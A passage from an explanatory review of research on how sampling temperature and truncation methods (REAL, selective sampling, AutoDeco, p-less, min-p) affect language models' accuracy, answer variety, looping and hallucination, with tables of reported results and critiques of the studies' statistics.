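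The method extends this trend to an imaginary model of infinite size and estimates its entropy, H∞. The difference between the actual model's entropy and H∞ serves as a measure of hallucination risk. REAL uses it to adjust the top-p cut-off, not the temperature:

p = exp(−(H − H∞)/c)

The constant c sets the balance between variety and caution. In the Opera House sentence, H is 1.57 for both the opening and the year. Suppose H∞ is 1.50 for the opening and 0.10 for the year, and c = 2. The cut-off is 0.97 for the opening and 0.48 for the year. REAL keeps as many of the most likely tokens as it can without their total probability exceeding the cut-off, which leaves four openings but only one year, 1973.

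Running a whole family of models at every step would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a helper model with 70 million weights to predict the entropy curve from the text so far. Although this model is too small to store details such as how many screenwriters a film had, it can learn that uncertainty is normal at the start of a clause but a warning sign in the middle of a name.

In tests of REAL, Pythia 6.9B continued 14,000 factual and non-factual sentences from the FactualityPrompts benchmark. An automatic check compared the continuations with Wikipedia, measuring how many sentences the relevant pages supported and how many named people, places and other entities were missing from them. At the same level of variety, REAL produced more factual text than top-p and two other truncation methods. A version that set the cut-off from the model's own entropy did worse, as expected if entropy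 alone can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Human ratings were less decisive. Paid raters compared REAL with top-p on 100 prompts and could look up the facts online. They rated REAL more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the rest were ties. Raters preferred REAL overall, by 29.5% to 17%. The helper also cannot check facts, so if larger models grow more certain of a wrong date, REAL will narrow the choice to that date.

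### Selective sampling: predicting where a random draw does damage

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, measure the damage directly. For a partly written answer x, let R(x) be 1 if finishing it greedily gives the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sampling risk is

risk(x) = R(x) − average of R(x followed by v)

where the average is over next tokens v drawn at the chosen temperature. The risk is the accuracy lost by making one random draw at that point and returning to greedy decoding.

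In one of their examples, cleats that normally cost 30 yen are on sale at two-thirds of the price. The model has correctly calculated the sale price, 20, and written "So the cleats cost". It gives "20" a probability of 68% and "30" a probability of 32%. After "20", greedy decoding reaches the correct total for the shopping trip, 115. After "30", it writes "30 − 20 = 10" and ends up with 105. The risk here equals the chance of drawing "30", which rises from 32% at T = 1 to 44% at T = 3.

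In 100 problems that the model had solved correctly, the researchers looked at every point where the top token was a whole number. The risk tended to increase with entropy. This supports lowering the temperature when the model is uncertain about numbers in arithmetic.

Calculating the risk requires knowing the right answer and generating many continuations, so a system can't do it for a new question. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict the risk. They took problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved with greedy decoding, tried the eight most likely tokens at each position (up to the 300th), finished each version greedily and labelled the position safe or risky. The classifier is a weighted sum of the model's activations from every layer. When it predicts high risk, the decoder takes the most likely token. Otherwise, the decoder samples at a high temperature with min-p.

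The training sets came from GSM8K (4,487 problems), a variant called GSM-Symbolic (2,300) and pre-algebra problems from a competition set (893). In the tests, the model answered each problem 25 times at a range of temperatures. The researchers plotted accuracy against the variety of wording among correct answers, and measured the area under the curve:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Pre-algebra |
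|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The classifier's advantage over min-p was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew at higher ones. At T = 1, the classifier chose greedy decoding for about 2% of tokens on GSM8K and 37% on pre-algebra. A classifier trained on pre-algebra also beat min-p on GSM-Symbolic, so what it learned applied beyond one set of problems. But each new model needs its own classifier.

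The classifier was trained only on problems that greedy decoding solved. Its labels therefore show where leaving the greedy path makes a right answer wrong, but not where it would correct a wrong answer. If the model wrongly ranks 1972 above 1973, this training doesn't teach the classifier to allow sampling there.

### AutoDeco: learning the temperature from worked solutions

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, train a model to set temperature and top-p at every token. Their system, AutoDeco, adds two small networks to a language model and leaves its weights unchanged. One network computes a temperature from the model's internal numbers for the current position. The other computes top-p from those numbers and the temperature.

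No one can label each token with its ideal temperature, so the networks learn from text. During training, the system rescales the logits with the predicted T, applies the predicted top-p, and checks how much probability is left for the token that actually comes next in a worked solution. It then adjusts both networks to increase that probability. Ordinary top-p would block this learning, because a small change in the cut-off usually has no effect and then suddenly removes a token. AutoDeco therefore uses a gradual version in training, which multiplies a token's probability by

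exp(−30 × max(0, C − p))

where C is the total probability of that token and all those ranked above it. A token for which C exceeds the cut-off by 0.1 keeps about 5% of its probability.

This training offers a way out of the dispute, because the best temperature depends on how often the top token turns out to be right. Suppose that in a certain kind of context the model gives two tokens 60% and 40%. If the first token is the actual next one 80% of the time, the T that predicts the text best is 0.29. If it is the actual next one 60% of the time, the best T is 1, and if the figure is 52%, the best T is about 5. The model looks equally uncertain in all three cases. (The example ignores top-p.)

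If trained on every token, the networks would learn to set T too low, because the model's top token matches the text at most positions. Wang and colleagues therefore ignored a large share of those easy tokens in training, for example 60%. They also reduced the weight of tokens to which the model assigned very low probability, which would otherwise have pushed T too high.

The training text consisted of solutions that the models themselves had written to problems from DeepMath-103K, a large maths collection. About 6,000 solutions and 400 training steps were enough. The researchers then tested four open models on four sets of competition maths and on four general tests, which covered graduate-level science, MMLU-Pro, programming and following instructions. These are the average percentages of single answers that were right:

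| Model | Tests | Greedy | T = 1 | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | Maths | 42.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | General | 48.4 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Maths | 30.6 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | General | 41.8 | 45.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | Maths | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | General | 68.8 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Maths | 51.5 | 56.6 | 58.1 |
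| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 56.6 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the general tests, the paper reports a gain of 4.4 points over T = 1, but the four individual scores average to a gain of 1.6 points.

Greedy decoding and T = 1 are weak baselines, since few developers would use either for every task. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best fixed temperature and top-p for each test, using the test questions themselves. AutoDeco scored within one point of that setting, which suggests that changing the temperature within an answer is not a large advantage in itself. AutoDeco's main benefit seems to be that developers don't have to search for a fixed setting. The best fixed temperature for Llama-Nemotron-8B was 0.8 on one maths set and 0.3 on the science questions, and a developer can't know in advance which kind of question a user will ask.

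AutoDeco also sometimes predicted lower temperatures when a prompt asked for certainty, as in "I hope the answers can be as certain as possible". The effect was unreliable until the researchers trained for it. After that, a request for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61 and had the intended effect on 99 of 100 questions. The researchers did not report whether the answers became more accurate.

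### Running costs and evidence on facts

All these methods change how the decoder samples from one token to the next, so in practice they are for model providers and people who run open-weight models.

| Method | What it needs at each token | Where tests showed gains |
|---|---|---|
| AdapT | A way to recognise the start of a code block | Code |
| KL-guided temperature | A second set of probabilities, calculated without the source | Answers and summaries based on a source |
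| EDT | The entropy of the next-token distribution | Overlap with reference texts |
| Greedy-Threshold | The top token's probability | Maths and reasoning, mostly with small models |
| Calibrated cut-offs | Token probabilities and a grid or formula prepared in advance | Maths and reasoning with small models |
| REAL sampling | A helper model with 70 million weights | Factuality of open-ended text |
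| Selective sampling | Internal numbers from every layer and a trained classifier | Maths |
| AutoDeco | Internal numbers and two small trained networks | Maths, science, general knowledge and code |

The added computation is usually small. AutoDeco made generation about 1.7% slower on average. KL-guided temperature adds more because it runs two decoding processes side by side. Zhang and colleagues estimate that EDT needs roughly half as much graphics memory as KL-guided temperature.

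There is much less evidence on facts than on maths and code. Of these methods, only REAL was tested by checking open-ended statements against an outside source. KL-guided temperature is meant to keep answers supported by a supplied document, which may itself be wrong. For several of the others, the closest thing to a test of factual knowledge is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the model usually reasons before it picks an answer. AutoDeco scored 1 to 3 points higher on it than sampling at T = 1, and selective sampling did slightly better than min-p on its law, history, philosophy and psychology questions. A model that picks the right option more often may still invent a date when it has to supply one itself.

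## What does temperature do to accuracy and variety?

When a model gives one answer per question, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually has little effect on its average accuracy. Above some temperature, which differs between models, the text becomes incoherent and accuracy falls sharply. Temperature matters more when a system draws many answers to the same question, because a higher temperature makes the answers vary more and one of them may be right.

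### One answer per question

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They built multiple-choice exams from ten question sets on subjects such as law, medicine and maths. All nine models took a 100-question exam, and GPT-3.5 also took one with 1,000 questions. The models answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. No model's accuracy changed significantly with temperature. On the larger exam the p-value was 0.40, so differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect.

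Average accuracy stayed steady, but results on individual questions changed with temperature. At T = 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none, while at higher temperatures its results were more mixed. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, as can happen when the model ranks the right answer first on some questions and lower on others.

Renze and Guven also raised GPT-3.5's temperature above 1. Accuracy dropped quickly and reached zero at about T = 1.6, where the text was incoherent. They recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it made answers more reproducible without reducing accuracy.

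Later models vary more in how they respond to temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on 50 school maths problems and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. Of the two 2026 models tested, Qwen3.5-9B was among the six with large losses and Gemma-4-E4B was among the other seven. Training can change how much accuracy a model loses at higher temperatures. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model, but Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38.

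At T = 1.3, the share of the fragile models' outputs that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but the models did not complete more wrong answers. In a sample of Llama-3.1's outputs that hit the limit, those from T = 1.3 were all degenerate text, while those from T = 0.7 were coherent answers cut short.

Removing unlikely tokens repaired most of this damage. On the fragile models, the best truncation method brought accuracy at T = 1.3 back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. On the robust models, no truncation method clearly beat plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but the test had so few questions that the true gain could be as large as 9 points.

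Reasoning can reverse the effect of temperature. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports tests of six models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature had almost no effect on two Gemma 4 models. When the others answered without reasoning, they did worse as temperature rose, but GPT-OSS-20B did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned first.

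Some reported differences are too small to interpret. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 31.4% at T = 0, 32.1% at T = 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at T = 1. The paper presents this as evidence that some randomness can help. But each figure comes from 156 attempts, so T = 0.4 produced only one more correct answer than T = 0 (50 versus 49).

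### How the chance of success changes on one question

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how temperature affects accuracy on each question separately. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), competition maths (MATH-500) and puzzles about what characters believe about each other's beliefs (Hi-ToM). They typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, up to 4.2, and plotted the chance that a single answer was right against the temperature.

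Nearly all the curves had a single peak and one of two shapes. If the greedy answer is right, the chance of success is 100% at T = 0 and falls as the temperature rises. If it is wrong, the chance starts at 0%, rises to a peak and then falls. Some randomness therefore helps on every question that greedy decoding gets wrong but the model can solve.

For some easy questions, accuracy peaks at a temperature just above zero. The greedy answer is wrong, but with a little randomness the model answers correctly most of the time.

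The fitting method allowed each curve only one peak, so the smooth curves alone can't show that second peaks never occur. However, the researchers report that very few questions departed from the pattern in the raw data, and that most of the departures could have been noise.

They also examined whether hard questions need different temperatures from easy ones. If P is the chance of success at a question's best temperature, they define its hardness as

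H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

Hardness is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. It is about 9.5 for a question with P = 10% and about 99.5 for one with P = 1%.

For each question, the study found the range of temperatures at which the chance of success was at least half its peak. Harder questions had narrower ranges, but the width shrank only with the logarithm of hardness. On MATH-500, a tenfold increase in hardness narrowed the range by about 0.39 for Qwen3-8B and by only 0.05 for Mistral. The best temperature could rise or fall as questions got harder. Excluding peaks close to zero, the average best temperature on MATH-500 rose from 0.74 among the easiest questions to 0.90 among the hardest for GPT-OSS-20B, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

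### Drawing many answers

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K answers is right. If each answer to a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a model always gets one question wrong at T = 0 but gets it right 2% of the time at a higher temperature. With 100 attempts at the higher temperature, it has an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Suppose the same change lowers its accuracy on another question from 100% to 70%. Ten attempts will still include a correct answer more than 99.99% of the time. The best temperature therefore tends to rise with the number of attempts, K, because more attempts make up for occasional sampling errors and give rare successes more chances to occur.

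In practice, researchers draw N answers, count the number c that are right, and calculate the chance that a random set of K of them includes at least one right answer:

pass@K = 1 − (N − c choose K) / (N choose K)

If 2 of 10 answers are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

These are the percentages of LiveCodeBench problems that two of the models solved in the tests by Orly and colleagues:

| Model | Answers drawn | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.9 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
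|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 26.6 | 38.0 | 43.8 | 47.4 | 42.0 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 512 | 37.3 | 66.0 | 79.5 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 34.4 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 61.1 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 75.1 | 59.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 512 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 80.5 |

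The figures leave out problems that the model solved less than once in 1,000 attempts even at its best temperature, so they overstate performance on the full benchmark. Mistral's best temperature was 0.3 for one attempt, 0.8 for 16 and 1.0 for 512. Mistral solved fewer problems with 512 attempts at a temperature of 0.1 than with 16 attempts at 0.5. GPT-OSS-20B did best at 0.8 or 0.9 for any number of attempts.

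Pass@K is useful when something can check the answers, as a test suite does for programs. Without a checker, a system can take a majority vote, which succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 45%, a hundred samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but the vote will usually return the wrong one. Extra variety therefore helps voting less than it helps pass@K. Very low temperatures can still hurt voting, as they did in the tests of TURN.

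### One temperature or several?

A system can also divide its attempts among several temperatures. Wu and colleagues tested this with four Qwen3 models, the largest of which had 8 billion weights. They drew 1,024 answers to each question at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy answer. They then compared the share of questions solved with 1,024 answers at T = 0.6 with the share solved by any answer at any temperature:

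| Benchmark | Average gain | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 points | 3.3 and 16.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 points | 6.7 and 10.0 |
| MATH500 | 3.2 points | 0.8 and 5.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.7 points | 4.0 and 7.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 10.1 points | 2.5 and 18.0 |

The average over all five benchmarks was 7.3 points, but the mixture used about 12 times as many answers as the single temperature. To test whether extra answers alone would help, the team drew 13,312 answers per question from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 on AIME 2025. After the team excluded right answers reached by invalid reasoning, these solved no more problems than the first 1,024. Spreading the answers over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems.

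The team's example of a problem that depends on temperature is less convincing. Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If the true chance of success were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 14% of the time.

Average accuracy in these tests was nearly the same at every temperature, as Renze and Guven had found with older models. Most correct answers came from easy questions that the model could solve at any temperature, so the rare successes on hard questions barely affected the average. To reduce the computation needed to sample at several temperatures, Wu and colleagues also used voting across temperatures to identify easy questions and stop sampling them early.

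Orly and colleagues compared mixing temperatures with using a single temperature, allowing the same number of answers for each. They calculated the best way to divide K attempts among all the temperatures they tested, then scored that division on questions left out of the calculation. For some values of K, the best mixture solved about 10% more questions than any single temperature used for every K. But when they chose the single temperature to suit K, this gain nearly disappeared. Across four models, three benchmarks and four values of K, the mixture never beat the best single temperature. The single temperature had a slight advantage in this comparison because they chose and scored it on the same questions.

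Mixing temperatures often gains little, as a simple example shows. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, and each has a 10% chance of success per attempt at its own best temperature and almost none at the other's. With 20 attempts per question, making ten at each temperature solves each question 65% of the time. Making all 20 at a temperature in between solves each question 71% of the time if the chance of success per attempt there is 6%, and 56% of the time if it is 4%. Mixing is better only when the chance at the middle temperature is less than about half the peak, and for most pairs of questions it is higher than that.

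The choice of temperature also matters mainly for questions whose hardness is close to K, the number of attempts. A system with 100 attempts will solve a question of hardness 5 at almost any sensible temperature, and will rarely solve one of hardness 10,000 at any temperature. Questions of similar hardness tend to share workable temperatures, so one value can suit most questions with hardness near K. A developer can therefore choose a temperature based on K, without estimating how hard each question is.

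On Hi-ToM, the best single temperature for Qwen3-8B was between 2.5 and 3.0, well above the range people normally use. The researchers kept only the hard questions, each with 15 options, so lucky guesses may explain part of this result. A random guess is right one time in 15, so guessing alone would solve most questions within a few dozen attempts.

### Does more variety mean better answers?

Tan and colleagues measured variety and accuracy on QASC, a set of science questions, while testing their truncation method, p-less sampling. At each step, p-less sums the squares of all the token probabilities and drops every token whose probability is below that sum. In the Canberra example, only Canberra stays at both temperatures. The sum is 0.38 at T = 1 (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), where Canberra has 50%, and 0.35 at T = 2, where Canberra has 42%.

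The variety score measures how rarely a text repeats its own phrases. The accuracy figures are for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and the variety scores probably are too.

| Method | Measure | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | Variety | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Top-p | Accuracy | 53.7% | 52.3% | 37.6% | 2.3% |
| Min-p | Variety | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
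| Min-p | Accuracy | 53.8% | 52.4% | 49.4% | 44.3% |
| P-less | Variety | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| P-less | Accuracy | 53.9% | 54.4% | 53.7% | 52.1% |

With top-p, variety was highest when almost every answer was wrong. Random text seldom repeats itself, so nonsense can get a high variety score. P-less kept accuracy steady, but variety hardly changed because the method removes most of the tokens that a higher temperature makes more likely. The score also measures variety only within each text, so it can't show whether two runs reach different answers.

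Too much randomness harmed stories as well. An automatic judge compared stories by the same model with versions sampled at T = 1 without truncation. The judge preferred the top-p stories in 62% of comparisons at T = 1, 4% at T = 1.5 and none at T = 2. It preferred the p-less stories in 55% of comparisons at T = 1 and 66% at T = 2.

### When the distribution is already narrow

Instruction training and the prompt can both narrow a model's distribution so much that raising the temperature adds little variety. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They told it to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives, and drew 500 answers to each question. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured their spread by the variance,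 which is 0 if all the answers are the same and 0.25 if they split evenly between the two ends.

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average variance only from 0.068 to 0.078, which was still lower than the variance among real respondents. At T = 0.9, the model playing a liberal gave the same answer to 17 of the questions all 500 times. Higher temperatures also produced more invalid answers.

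Even without a persona, Phi-3 gave less varied answers than people do. Williams and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same problem, particularly in instruction-trained models. Adding the persona narrowed the answers further, which the researchers attribute to the model relying on a single stereotype. They also tested OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with separate add-ons trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. It used no persona prompt, and its variance was 0.104 even at T = 0.6. Changing the training and the prompt therefore increased variety far more than raising the temperature did, although OpinionGPT often exaggerated the disagreement within a group.

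Raising the temperature had a similar limit in GPT-4, a larger model. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a study of simulated surveys, cites a 2025 finding that higher temperatures did not make GPT-4's written responses as varied as those of human participants.

### Why low temperatures can make reasoning models loop

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same text until they reach their length limit, especially at low temperatures. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open reasoning models on AIME problems, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive units of text appeared in it at least 20 times.

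All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more: at low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of responses, and one with 32 billion in 37%. Looping was also more common on hard problems. At T = 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. Its overall rate was 30%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it was trained on. If the small model had learned those solutions perfectly, it would not have looped much more than its teacher, so the researchers point to errors in learning as a main cause.

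They describe two ways such errors can produce loops. In the first, the model can't identify the correct next step but can easily repeat something it has already written. Suppose that at a difficult point the training text continues with the correct step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the correct step from four others divides the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding takes it, returns to the same point, and makes the same choice again. At T = 1 the model restates the fact only 30% of the time and soon moves on, though often with a wrong step. At T = 0.5 it restates the fact 48% of the time.

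The second kind of loop can occur even when no step is hard to learn. If several next steps are about equally good, small errors in training make the model slightly favour one of them. When a similar choice comes up later, the model tends to favour the same step again, and a low temperature turns that slight preference into a near-certainty. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake in a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because each time the model repeats a passage, it assigns a higher probability to continuing it.

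The researchers reproduced both kinds of loop in small models trained on artificial path-finding puzzles. They call a higher temperature a stopgap because it helps the model leave a loop without correcting what it failed to learn. Even at high temperatures, the OpenThinker models wrote longer responses than their teacher model.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with weights stored in only 2 bits each, which saves memory but damages the model. Switching the 32-billion-weight model from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 reduced the share of looping responses from 28.8% to 18.0%, raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, and shortened the average response from 10,248 tokens to 7,325. The switch made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, which looped or ran out of space in almost every response at both settings, with accuracy of 16 to 17%.

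Makers of reasoning models usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning tasks. The guide gives no measurements to support this. The experiments with open models make the warning plausible, but they did not include Gemini. The advice applies only to the earlier Gemini 3 models, since the temperature setting has no effect on later ones.

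## Does a lower temperature reduce hallucination or only variation?

Lowering the temperature can reduce both hallucination and variation, but its effect on hallucination depends on the starting temperature and on why the model makes errors. If the temperature is high enough to make the text incoherent, lowering it removes many false statements. In the largest recent test of factual memory, average results showed almost no change between temperatures of 0 and 1, although many individual answers changed. Published comparisons mostly report average error rates, which combine errors caused by random sampling, which a low temperature removes, with errors the model makes consistently, which remain.

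### Where hallucination rose with temperature

One early measurement used models that describe pictures. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected descriptions of 5,000 photographs and measured how many mentioned something that the picture did not show:

| T | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucination | 24.7% | 26.6% | 31.1% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

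The figures probably come from mPLUG-Owl, a model with about 7 billion weights, because its result under the default settings is also 35.9%. In a separate test, the researchers varied k in top-k truncation. The share was 42.4% with k = 5 and 24.7% with k = 1, which is greedy decoding. The share at T = 0.2 was also 24.7%. Random sampling under the default settings therefore added about 11 percentage points to a base of about 25% that lowering the temperature could not remove.

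The size of the effect is uncertain because the judge was inaccurate. It was a language model trained to compare each description with captions written by people, without access to the picture. Its verdicts matched human labels only 61% of the time. In a small labelled sample from mPLUG-Owl, it flagged 43% of the descriptions that contained a hallucination and 35% of those that did not. If those rates applied to the whole test, the flagged share would lie between 35% and 43% however often the model hallucinated. Most of the reported shares are below 35%, so the judge's rates must have been different on the full set. With 5,000 pictures, the steady rise is not due to chance, but part of it may reflect changes in wording that the judge misclassified as hallucination.

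In *HalluDial* (2024), Luo, Shen and colleagues found that few replies contained hallucinations at low temperatures and the rate was fairly stable, but it climbed steeply as the temperature kept rising. They gave models a conversation and a passage with the relevant facts, and asked for a reply of at most 80 words that made no claims beyond those facts. Accuracy on exam questions and the entropy measured by TURN follow a similar pattern. When the answer is in the prompt, the right tokens are probably much more likely than the alternatives, so a modest increase in temperature rarely makes the model choose wrong ones.

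The flat part of the curve may hide small changes, because this judge missed most hallucinations. At T = 1, it flagged an average of about 6% of the replies from five models. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 24% of replies from the same models, also sampled at T = 1. The judge agreed with GPT-4 on 79% of such replies, but a judge that never reported a hallucination would have agreed on about 76%.

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, had Llama-3.1-8B describe molecules from a text code for their structure. The descriptions became less consistent with reference descriptions as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. But another model, MolT5, had written the references, so a low score shows disagreement with MolT5 and not necessarily an error. Six of the seven models in the study also had low consistency, between 7% and 14%, at a temperature of 0.6.

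The researchers then added the descriptions to prompts that asked for predictions of properties such as toxicity. The quality of the predictions varied by no more than 3% across the temperatures, with no steady trend, so a change in measured hallucination made little difference to the task the descriptions were meant for.

### Where it barely changed

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' memory for obscure facts on which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others give 27 August, the date of her baptism. The models had no access to documents or search. They were instructed to give every value they recalled and to say so if they did not know.

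GPT-5.6-Sol sorted the answers into three groups. An answer counted as complete recall if it gave all the documented values, partial recall if it gave only some, and failed recall if it gave none or asserted a wrong one. In a separate check on four leading models, its labels matched those of human annotators on 90 to 93% of answers.

For the temperature test, four open models answered all 1,094 questions at T = 1 and at T = 0, with every other setting fixed:

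| Model | Complete, T = 1 | Complete, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16.0% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.8% | 11.3% | 29.5% | 30.4% |

Complete recall did not change significantly for any model. Failed recall fell slightly for three models and rose slightly for one. Failed recall includes admissions of ignorance as well as invented answers, so it is not quite a hallucination rate. If lowering the temperature had turned invented dates into replies of "I don't know", failed recall would have stayed the same.

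Many individual results can also change while the totals stay nearly equal. Gemma gave complete answers to 129 questions at T = 1 and 124 at T = 0, a net loss of five. Pan and colleagues' test, which compares how many questions switched in each direction, gave p-values of 0.53 or more. With a net loss of five, a p-value that high requires about 40 or more switches, for example 23 losses and 18 gains. A second run at T = 1 would also have differed from the first, so it isn't clear how many of the switches were due to the temperature.

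Switching on reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's complete recall by 13 points, while changing the temperature moved it by only 0.2 points. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models in the main test recalled all the values. For example, sources put the price of the Freedom 251, a cheap smartphone, at 4 or 7 dollars, but 24 models gave only one price, almost always 4 dollars, and the other eight failed.

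Older evidence on long answers supports the same conclusion. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) tested four base models with 7 to 12 billion weights on about 860 biomedical questions, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. GPT-4o split each answer into single claims, and a model connected to web search judged each claim true or false. The paper's text reports no consistent trend, while its graph caption describes a slight fall in accuracy as temperature rises. Either way, the effect was small. On the full set of 8,573 questions, at a temperature of 0.6, the same models' claims averaged 81 to 89% accuracy.

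The scoring may have hidden part of the effect. It left out noncommittal answers, deleted repeated sentences, and dropped any answer containing a claim the judge could not settle. Seo and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ones on 99 answers and found a correlation of 0.55, which is too weak for the automatic scores to reliably detect a difference of a point or two.

In one recent study, the average result was the opposite. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 made-up résumés to suit job advertisements. Several advertisements encouraged exaggeration, for instance by asking for experience with two cloud providers. The researchers then used fixed rules to check for four kinds of error: a cloud provider that the original role did not mention, a technology released after the role ended, missing bullet points,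 and altered company names or job titles.

| T | Detected errors | Average per résumé | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 2.48 | 3.84 |
| 0.3 | 53 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 1.72 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 45 | 1.80 | 3.63 |

T = 0 averaged 0.68 more errors per résumé than T = 1, with a standard error of about 1.1 if the two sets of results are treated as independent. That difference is too uncertain to show that T = 0 causes more errors. The standard deviation is larger than the average in every row, because many résumés had no detected errors and a few had many. Greedy decoding (T = 0) still produced 62 errors, 55 of which were unsupported cloud providers. The advertisement had probably made the false detail the model's most likely wording, which would make these settled errors.

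The rules also defined hallucination narrowly. An invented performance figure, such as a 90% cut in response times, went undetected unless the model also broke one of the four rules.

### Repetition in place of invention

A low temperature can reduce the number of invented facts by making a model repeat itself. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked older open models for more facts than exist. One prompt begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Under greedy decoding, weaker models often filled the rest of the list with repeated items. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased the number of invented items.

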